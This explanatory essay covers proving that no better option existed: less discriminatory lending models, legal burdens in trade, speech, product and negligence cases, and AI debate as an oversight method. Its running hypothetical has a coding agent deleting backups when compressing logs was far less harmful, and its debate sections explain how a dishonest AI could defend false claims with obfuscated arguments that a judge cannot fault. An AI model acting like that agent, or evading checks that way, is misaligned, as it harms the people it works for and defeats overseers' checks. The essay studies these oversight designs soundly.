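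The plaintiff now proposes a rule: approve every past borrower who repaid, reject every past borrower who defaulted, and approve all 2,000 new applicants. This rule is perfectly accurate on the past borrowers and has no disparity among the new applicants, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone can construct such a rule whenever no two applicants are identical.

A court would reject this rule, but ordinary models can have the same fault to a lesser degree. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that each applicant will do whatever the most similar past borrower did, is also perfectly accurate on the borrowers it learned from. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they held back during training. In court, there may be no held-back data, because the plaintiff may have used all the data to choose the alternative.

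Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. If both models are of the same type, such as two decision trees of the same depth, measuring them on the same representative data is usually enough. But if the company used a simple formula and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network, the network may have done better only by memorising the data, and the court has to judge whether its advantage would hold for future applicants.

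So even a breach doesn't always have a certificate that a checker can confirm by arithmetic. In the file example, the reviewer only needed to compare two sums because the expected harm of deleting each file was known. The court can calculate its sums just as easily, but those sums describe past applicants. Still, the court only has to rank two models.

Hindsight causes a further problem. Suppose a lender has two models that look equally accurate and fair, and it picks one arbitrarily. A year later, data on new applicants suggest that the other model would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think a court should ignore the new data when deciding whether the lender did wrong, because the lender could not have used them. But a court deciding which model the lender should use from now on has good reason to consider them.

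### How hard it is to find the fairest model

Laufer and colleagues study how hard it is to find a less discriminatory model by imagining a company that knows more about its applicants than any real one. For each type of applicant, the company knows what share of each group belongs to that type and how likely its members are to repay, and it chooses which types to approve. The utility of a choice is the share of good applicants approved minus a weighted share of bad applicants approved. Laufer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice has at least as much utility as the current model and a smaller disparity.

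Their proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to zero. Take the list 3, 5, 7 and −8. For each positive number, imagine a type containing twice that many men, and for each negative number, a type containing twice that many women. This gives types of 6, 10 and 14 men and one of 16 women, all of whom would repay. The current model approves only one other man, who has a type to himself. (Extra applicants who would default make the two groups the same size, and there are enough of them that approving them would cost too much utility.)

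Under the current model, approved men outnumber approved women by one, so an alternative has a smaller disparity only if it approves equal numbers of each. Approving the 6 men, the 10 men and the 16 women does this because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. Anyone who could always find a fairer model quickly could therefore solve the number problem quickly. It also follows that deciding whether *no* less discriminatory alternative exists is coNP-complete, so if NP ≠ coNP, some companies that comply have no short proof that they comply.

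In these hard cases, however, the current model is one person away from equal approval rates, and no court would care about a difference that small. Laufer and colleagues say a fast method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible disparity, but they leave the proof to the reader. In their appendix, they express closeness as a ratio, which cannot be right in general unless P = NP, because the smallest possible disparity in the hard cases is zero and only zero is within a fixed ratio of zero. The claim holds for a fixed margin, such as one percentage point. The company can round each type's contribution to the disparity and keep a table of the highest utility for each rounded total, much like the table for the files.

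A law that required an alternative to be better by more than this margin would be much easier to apply. A company within the margin would be safe, and a plaintiff who found a larger improvement would have evidence that the company hadn't searched properly. But the fast method needs the full information that Laufer and colleagues gave their imaginary company. They stress that their result doesn't show that a real company can learn a nearly fairest model from a sample of applicants, although other researchers have developed methods for that.

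For simple models, a computer can sometimes find the fairest one exactly. Laufer and colleagues describe work by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun on linear classifiers, which give an applicant points for things like income and debt and approve anyone above a cutoff. They search for a fairer classifier with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The search limits both the share of good applicants the classifier rejects and the share of bad applicants it approves. Software for solving such problems combines bounds with cases, as in the file example. If it runs to completion, it proves that no linear classifier within those limits has a smaller disparity on that dataset than the one it found. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of model, and the improvement may not carry over to new applicants.

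### Retraining a model up to 100 times

Laufer and colleagues also tried a search that any company could carry out. They trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset, which has census records from 1994 for 32,561 Americans. One kind of model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained 10,000 versions, each on a new random sample of the training records. They then drew between 2 and 100 of these versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity between men and women on a second set of records, and measured that version's disparity on a third set. They repeated this procedure 2,000 times for each number of versions.

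The forest chosen from 100 versions had a disparity about one percentage point lower than the average version, and its utility was slightly higher. Other models gave different results. For the forest, the researchers also tried changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training.

| Model | What they varied | Change in disparity (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often they picked the version that proved fairest |
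|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Training records | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Decision tree | Training records | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training records | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |

The decision tree's disparity fell most. Logistic regression became fairer, but its utility fell significantly. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with very little initial disparity, no search produced a significant improvement.

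The last column matters for companies that search in good faith. With the resampled forests, the chosen version was the fairest of the 100 on the third set of records only 37% of the time. In the other 63% of cases, a company doing the same would have rejected a model that later proved fairer, and would have the evidence in its files. Some legal scholars have suggested holding companies liable for considering and rejecting such models. A company that never searched would have no rejected models on file, so this rule would not reach it. Laufer and colleagues advise against such liability, since even a careful search produces these rejects.

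A company searching for a less discriminatory model also has to decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule. Before starting, the company states what it costs to train another model and how much a reduction in disparity is worth. If a model costs $200 and each percentage point is worth $10,000, another model is worth training only if it is expected to reduce the disparity by more than 0.02 percentage points. After each model, the procedure calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from the next one, and the company can stop once the limit falls below 0.02. The limit holds with high probability even though the company decides when to stop by looking at the results. The company can then show a court the calculation.

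In tests on public credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each further model improved results by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. But like any failed search, this one only supports conclusions about the process that generated the models. If the company always trains on the same ten facts about each applicant, the calculation can't show how adding an eleventh would have changed the results. The company also decides how much a percentage point of improvement is worth, and can justify stopping almost immediately by setting that value low enough.

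### Testing whether any better algorithm exists

Two economics papers try to avoid generating alternatives one by one. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) represent each algorithm by its error rates for two groups. Suppose a lender's algorithm misjudges 20% of men and 30% of women. An algorithm with error rates of 20% and 25% would be better, because it makes no more errors in either group and the gap between the groups is smaller. One with rates of 10% and 28% would not be better in this sense, because it widens the gap from 10 points to 18. An algorithm is on the frontier if no possible algorithm is better in this sense.

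Let *E* be the set of all pairs of error rates that some algorithm can achieve, and let *C* be the set of pairs that would be at least as good as the lender's, whether or not any algorithm can achieve them. *E* has no dents, because a lender can mix two algorithms by choosing between them at random for each applicant, and the mixture's error rates lie on the straight line between theirs. Liu and Molinari prove that the lender is on the frontier exactly when a straight line separates *C* from *E*. In symbols, let *h*<sub>S</sub>(*q*) be how far a set *S* extends in direction *q*. The lender is on the frontier exactly when some direction *q* gives

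*h*<sub>C</sub>(*q*) + *h*<sub>E</sub>(−*q*) = 0

This makes the problem much simpler, because we can find how far *E* extends in a given direction without searching through algorithms. The direction sets a weight for each group's errors. The best algorithm then decides separately for each kind of applicant, defined by income, age and so on, approving them if approval has the lower expected weighted loss and rejecting them otherwise. Laufer and colleagues' problem is hard partly because their company must approve or reject each type as a whole. If it could approve a fraction of a type at random, its problem would become a linear program, just as the file problem did when the agent could delete part of a file.

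Lenders have only a sample of applicants, so *E* and *C* are estimates. Liu and Molinari therefore treat "no less discriminatory alternative exists" as the null hypothesis, which they assume is true unless the data are strong evidence against it. At the usual 5% level, and with a large sample, the test wrongly rejects this hypothesis for at most about 5% of companies that are on the frontier. Rejecting it is evidence of a breach, even though nobody has produced the better algorithm. Failing to reject it doesn't prove compliance, because the sample may have been too small.

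Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, bring the test closer to the legal question. Disparate impact cases usually concern the gap in approval rates. The earlier paper measured fairness by the gap in error rates, but the new method can use either. The test still differs from the law because the paper counts an alternative as less discriminatory if it is more accurate for one group and no worse in any other respect. Rejecting the null hypothesis could therefore mean only that the lender's algorithm could have been more accurate, not that any disparity was avoidable.

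Liu and colleagues also deal with the missing repayment records of rejected applicants, in two ways. One approach assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics, which is doubtful if loan officers also relied on unrecorded interviews. The other makes no assumption about why records are missing. It supposes, in the lender's favor, that the lender's algorithm was right about every applicant whose outcome is unknown. If a better algorithm exists even then, Liu and colleagues can construct a single algorithm that is more accurate for both groups, with no greater disparity, whatever the missing outcomes were. So far they have a statistical test only for the first approach, and their software and applications to real data are still under development.

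Plaintiffs trying to show that a less discriminatory model was available often can't get the company's model or training data, which companies treat as trade secrets, and can rarely afford to train a comparable model. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models, fitting a curve to their accuracy and disparity, and extending the curve to models as large as the company's. The plaintiff would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the company's model and training set are. The method worked in simulations, including some that violated its assumptions, but simulated data are a much easier test than a real hiring system.

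### What an open-ended setting lacks

The frontier tests cover infinitely many algorithms, so having many options doesn't by itself prevent checking. The tests can cover so many because they assume the options have a lot in common. They assume that every algorithm takes the same recorded facts about an applicant and returns a probability of approval, and that everyone agrees how to measure accuracy and fairness. They also assume that the applicants are a random sample from one population, and that the loss from approving one doesn't depend on which others the lender approves.

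None of these assumptions holds for the coding agent with the full disk. Its options include compressing the logs, emailing the administrator and changing a setting on the nightly job, and no common formula generates all three. It faced that full disk only once, so there is no sample for estimating how harmful each option would have been. Its actions also affect one another, since clearing a cache may make deleting anything else unnecessary.

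A lender has options that frontier tests leave out. It could ask applicants for records of their rent payments, predict repayment over five years instead of two, or offer smaller loans to people it now rejects. Laufer and colleagues set aside challenges to a company's data and to what its model predicts, though a plaintiff could raise either in court. Passing a frontier test would be evidence that a company used its data well, but the company might still have had a less discriminatory alternative that used different data.

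### The law in 2026

Federal support for disparate-impact claims in lending has weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a lender could break the law through a neutral policy with a disparate impact. The bureau had in recent years called on companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives, as Hays and colleagues note. Borrowers can still argue that the act itself covers disparate impact, but they can no longer rely on the regulation.

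The rule doesn't change employment law. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact, including the provision on alternative practices, into Title VII, and an agency can't repeal a statute. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but workers can still bring their own cases.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The act also applies to mortgages, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims despite the change to Regulation B. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has changed its position on how much an alternative may cost. Hays and colleagues quote its 2020 statement that companies need not accept "materially greater costs" and its 2023 statement that some extra cost doesn't rule out an alternative.

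The federal rule on credit doesn't repeal state discrimination laws. Laufer and colleagues list authorities that have told companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives while developing their algorithms, including New York's financial regulator, in a 2024 letter to insurers, and New Jersey's attorney general, in guidance from January 2025. A lender that operates nationally may therefore still need to look for such alternatives and keep a record of its search.

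## Who must name the alternative in legal disputes

Courts regularly decide whether someone had a better option, although no judge could list all the options. They require one side to name an alternative and examine only what that side names. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff names the alternative at the third step. Similar rules exist in trade law, constitutional law, product liability and employment law. The rules differ in who must prove what once a side has named an alternative.

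### Antigua and online gambling

In 2003 the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about US laws that stopped its companies from taking online bets from Americans. The United States had agreed to open its market to foreign gambling services. But Article XIV(a) of the trade agreement allows restrictions necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, and the United States said it needed its laws to prevent money laundering, fraud, and underage and compulsive gambling.

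In 2004 a WTO panel ruled that the United States should have explored every reasonably available alternative first, and that it had failed to do so because it refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, reversed this ruling in *US–Gambling* (2005) and set out the following procedure.

1. The defending state presents evidence that its measure is necessary, covering the importance of the aim, how far the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade (paragraphs 306 and 310).
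2. If this evidence is good enough, the measure counts as necessary unless the complaining state names an alternative (paragraphs 310 and 311).
3. If the complaining state names one, the defending state has to show why it was not "reasonably available" (paragraph 311).

In paragraph 309 the Appellate Body said that a defending state need not "identify the universe of less trade-restrictive alternative measures" and rule out each one. It called that burden impracticable and often impossible.

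Under paragraph 308, an alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, for example because the state cannot adopt it or could do so only at prohibitive cost. The alternative must also give the state the level of protection it wants. In *United States*, a commentary on the case, Ortino (2008) identifies two new features of the ruling: the division of the burden of proof and the express exclusion of theoretical alternatives. He thinks this exclusion gives panels some flexibility when the defending state is a developing country.

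The panel had treated negotiation with Antigua as an alternative to the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed in paragraph 317, because nobody could compare the unknown result of negotiations with the ban. Antigua objected that the panel had considered only the alternatives Antigua named, even though Antigua never had a proper chance to answer the US defence. The Appellate Body replied in paragraph 320 that the panel did not have to look for alternatives that Antigua had failed to identify. With no alternatives left, it found in paragraph 327 that the US laws were necessary.

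If Antigua had proposed that the United States license foreign websites that checked customers' ages, limited their losses and reported large transfers, the United States would have had to show that licensing was unworkable or would protect Americans less well. It might have succeeded, since the panel had accepted that online gambling was unusually fast, anonymous and easy to enter. But nobody tested this alternative. The finding that the laws were necessary therefore means only that the United States presented good evidence and Antigua named nothing better, not that nothing better existed.

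A defending state can rule out almost every alternative short of a ban by claiming that it will tolerate no underage gambling at all, just as an agent can describe its objective to suit its choice. The Appellate Body partly guarded against this in paragraph 304 by saying that panels need not accept a state's own description of its aims. Ortino adds that judges have some discretion to decide what level of protection a state is really pursuing.

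The United States still lost the case because it failed another condition of Article XIV, which forbids states to apply their restrictions in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appears to let US companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. In paragraphs 369 to 372, the Appellate Body found that the United States had not shown that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign companies, but expressly declined to decide whether US companies were in fact exempt. The United States later argued that it could comply by supplying the missing proof, without changing any law. A second panel rejected this argument and concluded in March 2007 that the United States had not complied.

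Antigua gained little from winning. It claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, according to the US Trade Representative's *Statement Internet Gambling*, but the arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by only $21 million a year. Ordinary trade sanctions would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States (ASIL, *The WTO Gambling Dispute*), so Antigua asked to suspend protection for US intellectual property instead. It announced plans to do so in January 2013 (Intellectual Property Watch, *WTO Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection*, 2013). By September 2017, the United States owed about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to New (2017), *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists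 it as pending.

### Free speech, product design and accommodation

The US government had a harder task in the Supreme Court case *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Congress had made it a crime to post commercial web content that was "harmful to minors", with a penalty of up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Publishers could defend themselves by showing that they had restricted children's access, for example by asking for a credit card. Publishers and others challenged the law and proposed filtering software as an alternative that would restrict less speech.

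The court held that the government had to prove that the proposed alternatives would be less effective than the law, and that it hadn't done so. Filters might even work better, because they can block foreign websites and email. Adults can also switch them off. The government argued that filters were not an available alternative, because Congress may not force people to use them. The court answered that Congress could encourage their use, for instance by giving schools and libraries strong incentives. It therefore upheld an order blocking enforcement of the law pending a full trial.

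Four years earlier, in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled against the government because the record was silent on how a proposed way of blocking sexual television channels compared with the government's restriction. In *US–Gambling*, by contrast, the lack of evidence about alternatives helped the government, because nobody had named a suitable one. (The Supreme Court does not apply this test to every law on online pornography. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks under a more lenient test, which does not demand the least restrictive option.)

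In US product liability, the injured person usually has to name a safer design and support it with evidence. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law published in 1998, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Someone burned when a heater tipped over might propose a $2 switch that turns the heater off when it tilts. They would have to prove that the switch was feasible when the company sold the heater and would have reduced the harm. Expert evidence can be enough, without a working prototype. Not every state follows the Restatement, and some ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect.

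Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss how these rules might apply to AI agents. They observe that a design case can resemble a negligence case, because courts assess a manufacturer's care by looking at existing alternative designs. The Restatement's test is broader, since an alternative can count even if no company has ever sold it.

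Reasonable accommodation law divides the burden more evenly between employee and employer. In *US Airways, Inc. v. Barnett* (2002), an airline employee had moved to a less demanding job in the mailroom. When colleagues with more seniority became able to bid for the job, he asked to keep it, and the airline refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee must first show that an accommodation seems reasonable "in the run of cases". The employer must then show that it would cause undue hardship in the particular circumstances.

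An accommodation that conflicts with a seniority system is ordinarily unreasonable. The employee can still show special circumstances, for example that the employer makes exceptions so often that one more would hardly matter. In *Reasonable Accommodation After Barnett* (2003), the National Council on Disability, a US government agency, objected that the separate test of reasonableness now let employers refuse accommodations that would cause them no undue hardship.

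These burdens apply in court, but the search for an accommodation should start earlier. When an employee asks for one, the employer should discuss the possibilities with them, in what lawyers call the interactive process. According to official guidance reproduced in Corada's *Burdens of Proof*, the ruling in *Barnett* left this process unchanged. The discussion is useful because each side may know of options the other would miss. A cashier who can't stand for a whole shift knows whether a stool would help, and the employer knows whether a desk job is about to become vacant.

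The burden of proof matters most when the evidence about a named alternative is evenly balanced.

| Dispute | Who names the alternative | Who wins if the evidence about it is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restriction (*US–Gambling*) | The complaining state | The complaining state |
| Speech restriction (*Ashcroft*) | The law's challengers | The challengers |
| Product design (section 2(b)) | The injured person | The manufacturer |
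| Accommodation (*Barnett*) | The employee, ideally after both sides have searched | The employer if the doubt is about reasonableness, the employee if it is about hardship |

### Choosing which precaution to name

The legal scholar Mark Grady pointed out in *Untaken Precautions* (1989) that the claimant in a negligence case also determines what the court will discuss. The claimant picks a precaution that the defendant did not take, and the lawyers, judge and jury then argue about it. The legal scholar Bruce Chapman, quoted in Guttel's *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (2007), says the claimant has to show that the precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it.

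These two requirements are in tension because a more elaborate precaution is more likely to have prevented the accident but less likely to have been worth its cost. Suppose the barge had a 0.1% daily chance of breaking loose and causing a $25,000 loss, and its owner took no precautions. The claimant could name any of the following precautions.

| Precaution | Daily cost | Share of accidents it would prevent | Daily expected loss it would remove | Worth taking? | Would probably have prevented this accident? |
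|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tug standing by | $40 | 100% | $25 | No | Yes |
| An attendant | $10 | 80% | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| An extra check of the ropes | $1 | 10% | $2.50 | Yes | No |

The claimant wins only by naming the attendant as the alternative. If they name the tug, the owner can reply that it would have cost too much. If they name the extra check, they can show that the owner was careless not to make it, but the barge would probably have broken loose anyway. The owner's conduct is the same in all three cases, so a loss may reflect the lawyer's choice of alternative more than what the owner did.

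A defendant who adopts new safety equipment may also give claimants more alternatives to name. Grady (2009) notes in *Unavoidable Accident* that using new safety technology can make a court more likely to blame an accident on negligence. For example, a patient's death might look unavoidable in a hospital without a monitor. Once the hospital has installed one with an alarm, a claimant can argue that a nurse should have responded to the alarm faster.

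### Breaches that nobody can name

When one side must name the alternative, a tribunal only has to compare the defendant's choice with the options that side proposes. Three proposals require only three comparisons, even if the defendant had a billion options. But the result depends on how good the proposals were.

A verdict for the defendant is better evidence of compliance when claimants are better at finding the alternatives the defendant had. Suppose that the defendant had a better alternative in 50 of 100 disputes, and that the claimant finds and proves it in 30 of those 50. If courts never wrongly find a breach, defendants win the other 70 disputes, and a better alternative existed in 20 of those, or 29%. If claimants could find and prove it in 45 disputes, defendants would win 55, and a better alternative would have existed in only 5 of those, or 9%.

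Claimants often lack the information they need to name an alternative. An employee may not know which jobs are vacant, and a borrower rarely sees the lender's model. US courts can order a company to hand over documents, but the claimant still has to know what to ask for and how to interpret the answer.

Searching also costs money. If an engineer would charge $60,000 to test whether a precaution works and the claimant expects to recover $40,000, the claimant has no financial reason to hire the engineer, even if a hundred other companies could use the answer. Hemel (2016) emphasises these wider benefits in *Tort Law as a Public Good*. Litigants pay for the evidence, and the verdicts based on it help show everyone which precautions are worth taking.

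Hemel makes a similar point about companies. A whole industry may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because no single company gains enough from investigating it. For example, if no barge owner has ever checked whether attendants are worth having, then every owner doing without one is weak evidence that they aren't. Hemel concludes that courts should look beyond industry custom when they decide how much care to require.

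### Judging after the accident

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and find a breach where there was none. Negligence depends on what the defendant should have known beforehand, but a jury knows how things turned out. Psychologists use the term "hindsight bias" for the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects negligence judgements with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each listened to one of three versions of a recording of about half an hour, with slides. In the foresight version, a city's planning committee was deciding whether to employ someone to operate a new drawbridge in winter, when the river was normally frozen. An operator could raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. In the hindsight version, a trial, the city had decided against an operator, debris had become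 stuck under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The third version was the same trial, but the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out.

The witnesses gave parallel evidence in every version. Kamin and Rachlinski also used the Hand formula to calculate how likely a flood had to be to make hiring an operator worthwhile, and told all the participants that percentage. Only 24% of the foresight group would have hired the operator, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). A majority of the hindsight group found the city negligent for not hiring one. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

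The participants were students who decided alone, with only about 25 per group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The groups also had different roles, with one deciding how to spend public money and the others judging a claim for compensation. However, that difference doesn't easily explain why the hindsight group gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood.

A small change in the estimate can reverse the verdict. Suppose an operator costs $50,000 a winter and a flood would cost $1 million. Hiring the operator is then worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5%. A jury that would have put the chance at 3% before the flood, but puts it at 8% afterwards, will find the city negligent on the same evidence. If the city faces 40 unlikely accidents, each with its own $50,000 precaution, it would have to spend $2 million a year to avoid such verdicts, because a claimant will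 always name the precaution that would have prevented the accident that happened.

Both groups in the experiment heard about the bridge operator, so nobody had to think of that option, and the experiment doesn't directly show that hindsight makes alternatives look more available than they were. An alternative is plausibly also easier to think of after an accident, since a barge stuck under a bridge immediately suggests raising the bridge, but testing this would require asking people to come up with the alternatives themselves.

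*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that people who cause accidents have been careless. A juror with outcome bias could accept that a flood had been very unlikely and still blame the city, so correcting the juror's estimate of the probability would not be enough.

Hindsight can bias professional judges too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges considered a criminal case involving negligence. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm was significantly more foreseeable, and so found negligence more often. Earlier evidence on judges had been sparse and inconsistent.

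Some scholars have suggested splitting a trial so that jurors assess the defendant's conduct before they hear what happened. But jurors can guess that something went wrong because, as The Jury Expert points out, there would be no trial otherwise. Hindsight is less of a problem when a court is deciding what someone may do from now on, such as which model a lender should use. In *Ashcroft*, for example, the Supreme Court wanted the trial court to consider new filtering technology and two newer laws that might restrict speech less.

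Companies that review AI agents can hide the outcome more easily than courts can. They can give a reviewer the log up to the moment the coding agent deleted the backups, mixed in with logs from cases where nothing went wrong. They should also hide the outcome from whoever proposes the alternatives, because someone who knows that the company later needed its backups will look mainly for ways to keep them.

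## Using a second AI system to look for better alternatives

Courts rely on claimants to name a better alternative, but claimants often lack the information or money to find one. A company that runs an AI agent can give this job to a second AI system, the challenger. After the agent acts, the challenger proposes another action the agent could have taken. A judge, either a person or another AI system, then decides only which of the two actions was better. If the coding agent deletes the backups and the challenger proposes compressing the logs, the judge compares an expected harm of $2,000 with one of $20.

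### A contest between two answers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through contests in which two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while its challenger says Bali. A judge who hears only "Alaska" can't tell whether there is anywhere better, but may well be able to choose between Alaska and Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, and the challenger names a better one whenever one exists, the first system can win only by starting with the best destination.

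The contest suits the claim "nothing is better" because, although the claim covers every *b* in the option set *O*, the challenger picks only one and the judge checks one inequality, *h*(*a*) ≤ *h*(*b*). Choosing the best action in the first place means finding an *a* that makes a longer claim true, namely that there is an *a* such that, for every *b*, *h*(*a*) ≤ *h*(*b*). Problems of this form belong to a class one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, and each further round of debate adds another quantifier ("there is" or "for every").

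Irving and colleagues show that perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checked answers without a debate could settle only questions in NP. But the theorem assumes that neither player ever misses a winning move.

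Extra rounds help when the judge can't rank two options unaided. Suppose one system recommends Alaska to a traveller and a challenger proposes Bali. Bali looks better until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and then Alaska looks better until the challenger replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first system may not switch to Hawaii during the exchange. If it does, the challenger should win, because Bali was already enough to refute Alaska. Similarly, an agent that deleted the backups can't defend itself by naming an option even better than compressing the logs.

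Rounds can also break a long calculation into small pieces. Suppose a system claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. It has to divide its total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If it correctly gives 97 for the lower half, it must give 76 for the upper half, which contains only 75. The challenger picks the upper half, and the system has to divide that total too. After ten divisions, the system and the challenger disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

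All this relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can show where this is true, and they report a small one. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. After six pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

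The debates made a weak judge much better at ranking two given answers. But the researchers gave one player the right answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a challenger can find an option that nobody has listed. People may also be worse judges than the program in one respect, since they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A judge who considers deleting old backups routine may reject a better alternative even after hearing a good argument for it.

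### Challengers with limited computing power

The 2018 theory puts no limit on how much either system can compute. A real challenger could be right and still lose because the winning reply would take too long to find. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras design debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements also stays fixed, however long the disputed calculation is. This requires the honest side to be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check, given enough time.

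An agent choosing which files to delete can sometimes prove that its choice was the best. If the total loss is the sum of the losses from each deleted file, the agent can write out its table of smallest losses. If the table contains an error, the challenger points to the first wrong entry, and the judge recalculates it from the two earlier entries it depends on. The judge can therefore check the proof with one small sum. But when many of the files depend on each other, a complete proof may have to cover every subset, which soon makes it too long to write out.

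Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, makes this objection in general terms. Requiring a complete argument of manageable length rules out many cases where an AI system can find a good strategy but nobody could check the reasoning behind it. He adds that the theory needs human judgements to be correct and unbiased.

### Arguments too large to fault

Breaking an argument into pieces saves the judge work, but it also makes some false claims very hard to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The system divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The challenger can run a quick test which shows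 that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To win, the challenger has to pick the range that contains a factor, and no known method can find that range in a reasonable time.

The system that made the claim can't find the range either, so it doesn't need to know where its own argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how such arguments had arisen in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

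An agent could defend the claim that nothing was better in the same way, by dividing its options into deleting files, compressing files, moving files and changing the nightly job, and claiming that no group contains a better option than the one it chose. The challenger may have good reason to doubt this, for example because almost every similar server had a better solution, but it loses if it can't say which group contains the better option.

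Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. In their version, a system called the prover makes the claim, and another called the estimator challenges it.

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
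4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, provided the prover named the direction of the error correctly. Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into four ranges. The estimator doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it gives each a 75% chance of not containing it. The range the prover picks probably doesn't contain it, in which case the estimate was 25 percentage points too low. If the prover divides that range into four again, the error falls to about 6 points, and after another division to less than 2, so the prover earns little from an argument whose flaw neither system can find.

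An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation, as long as each claim has only a few parts. Each extra part raises the limit on the estimator's work more than eightfold. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong. This definition comes from a July 2026 revision that corrects an error in the original theorem.

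For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the claim that most studies support the drug, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. The claim that no option is better is much less stable, because one mistake overturns it. If an agent divides its options into *q* groups and each group has a probability *ε* of containing something better, the probability that at least one does can be as high as *qε*. So *ρ* is *q*, the highest value possible for an argument with *q* parts.

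This makes the guarantee weak for best-option norms. Under the theorem, an honest prover's average reward is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of times the argument is divided. With 1,024 groups and ten halvings, *ρ* is 2 and the average reward may be as low as 1/2,048. To keep a dishonest prover's gains below that, the estimator may need computation that includes a factor of more than four million. By that measure, examining all 1,024 groups would take less computation.

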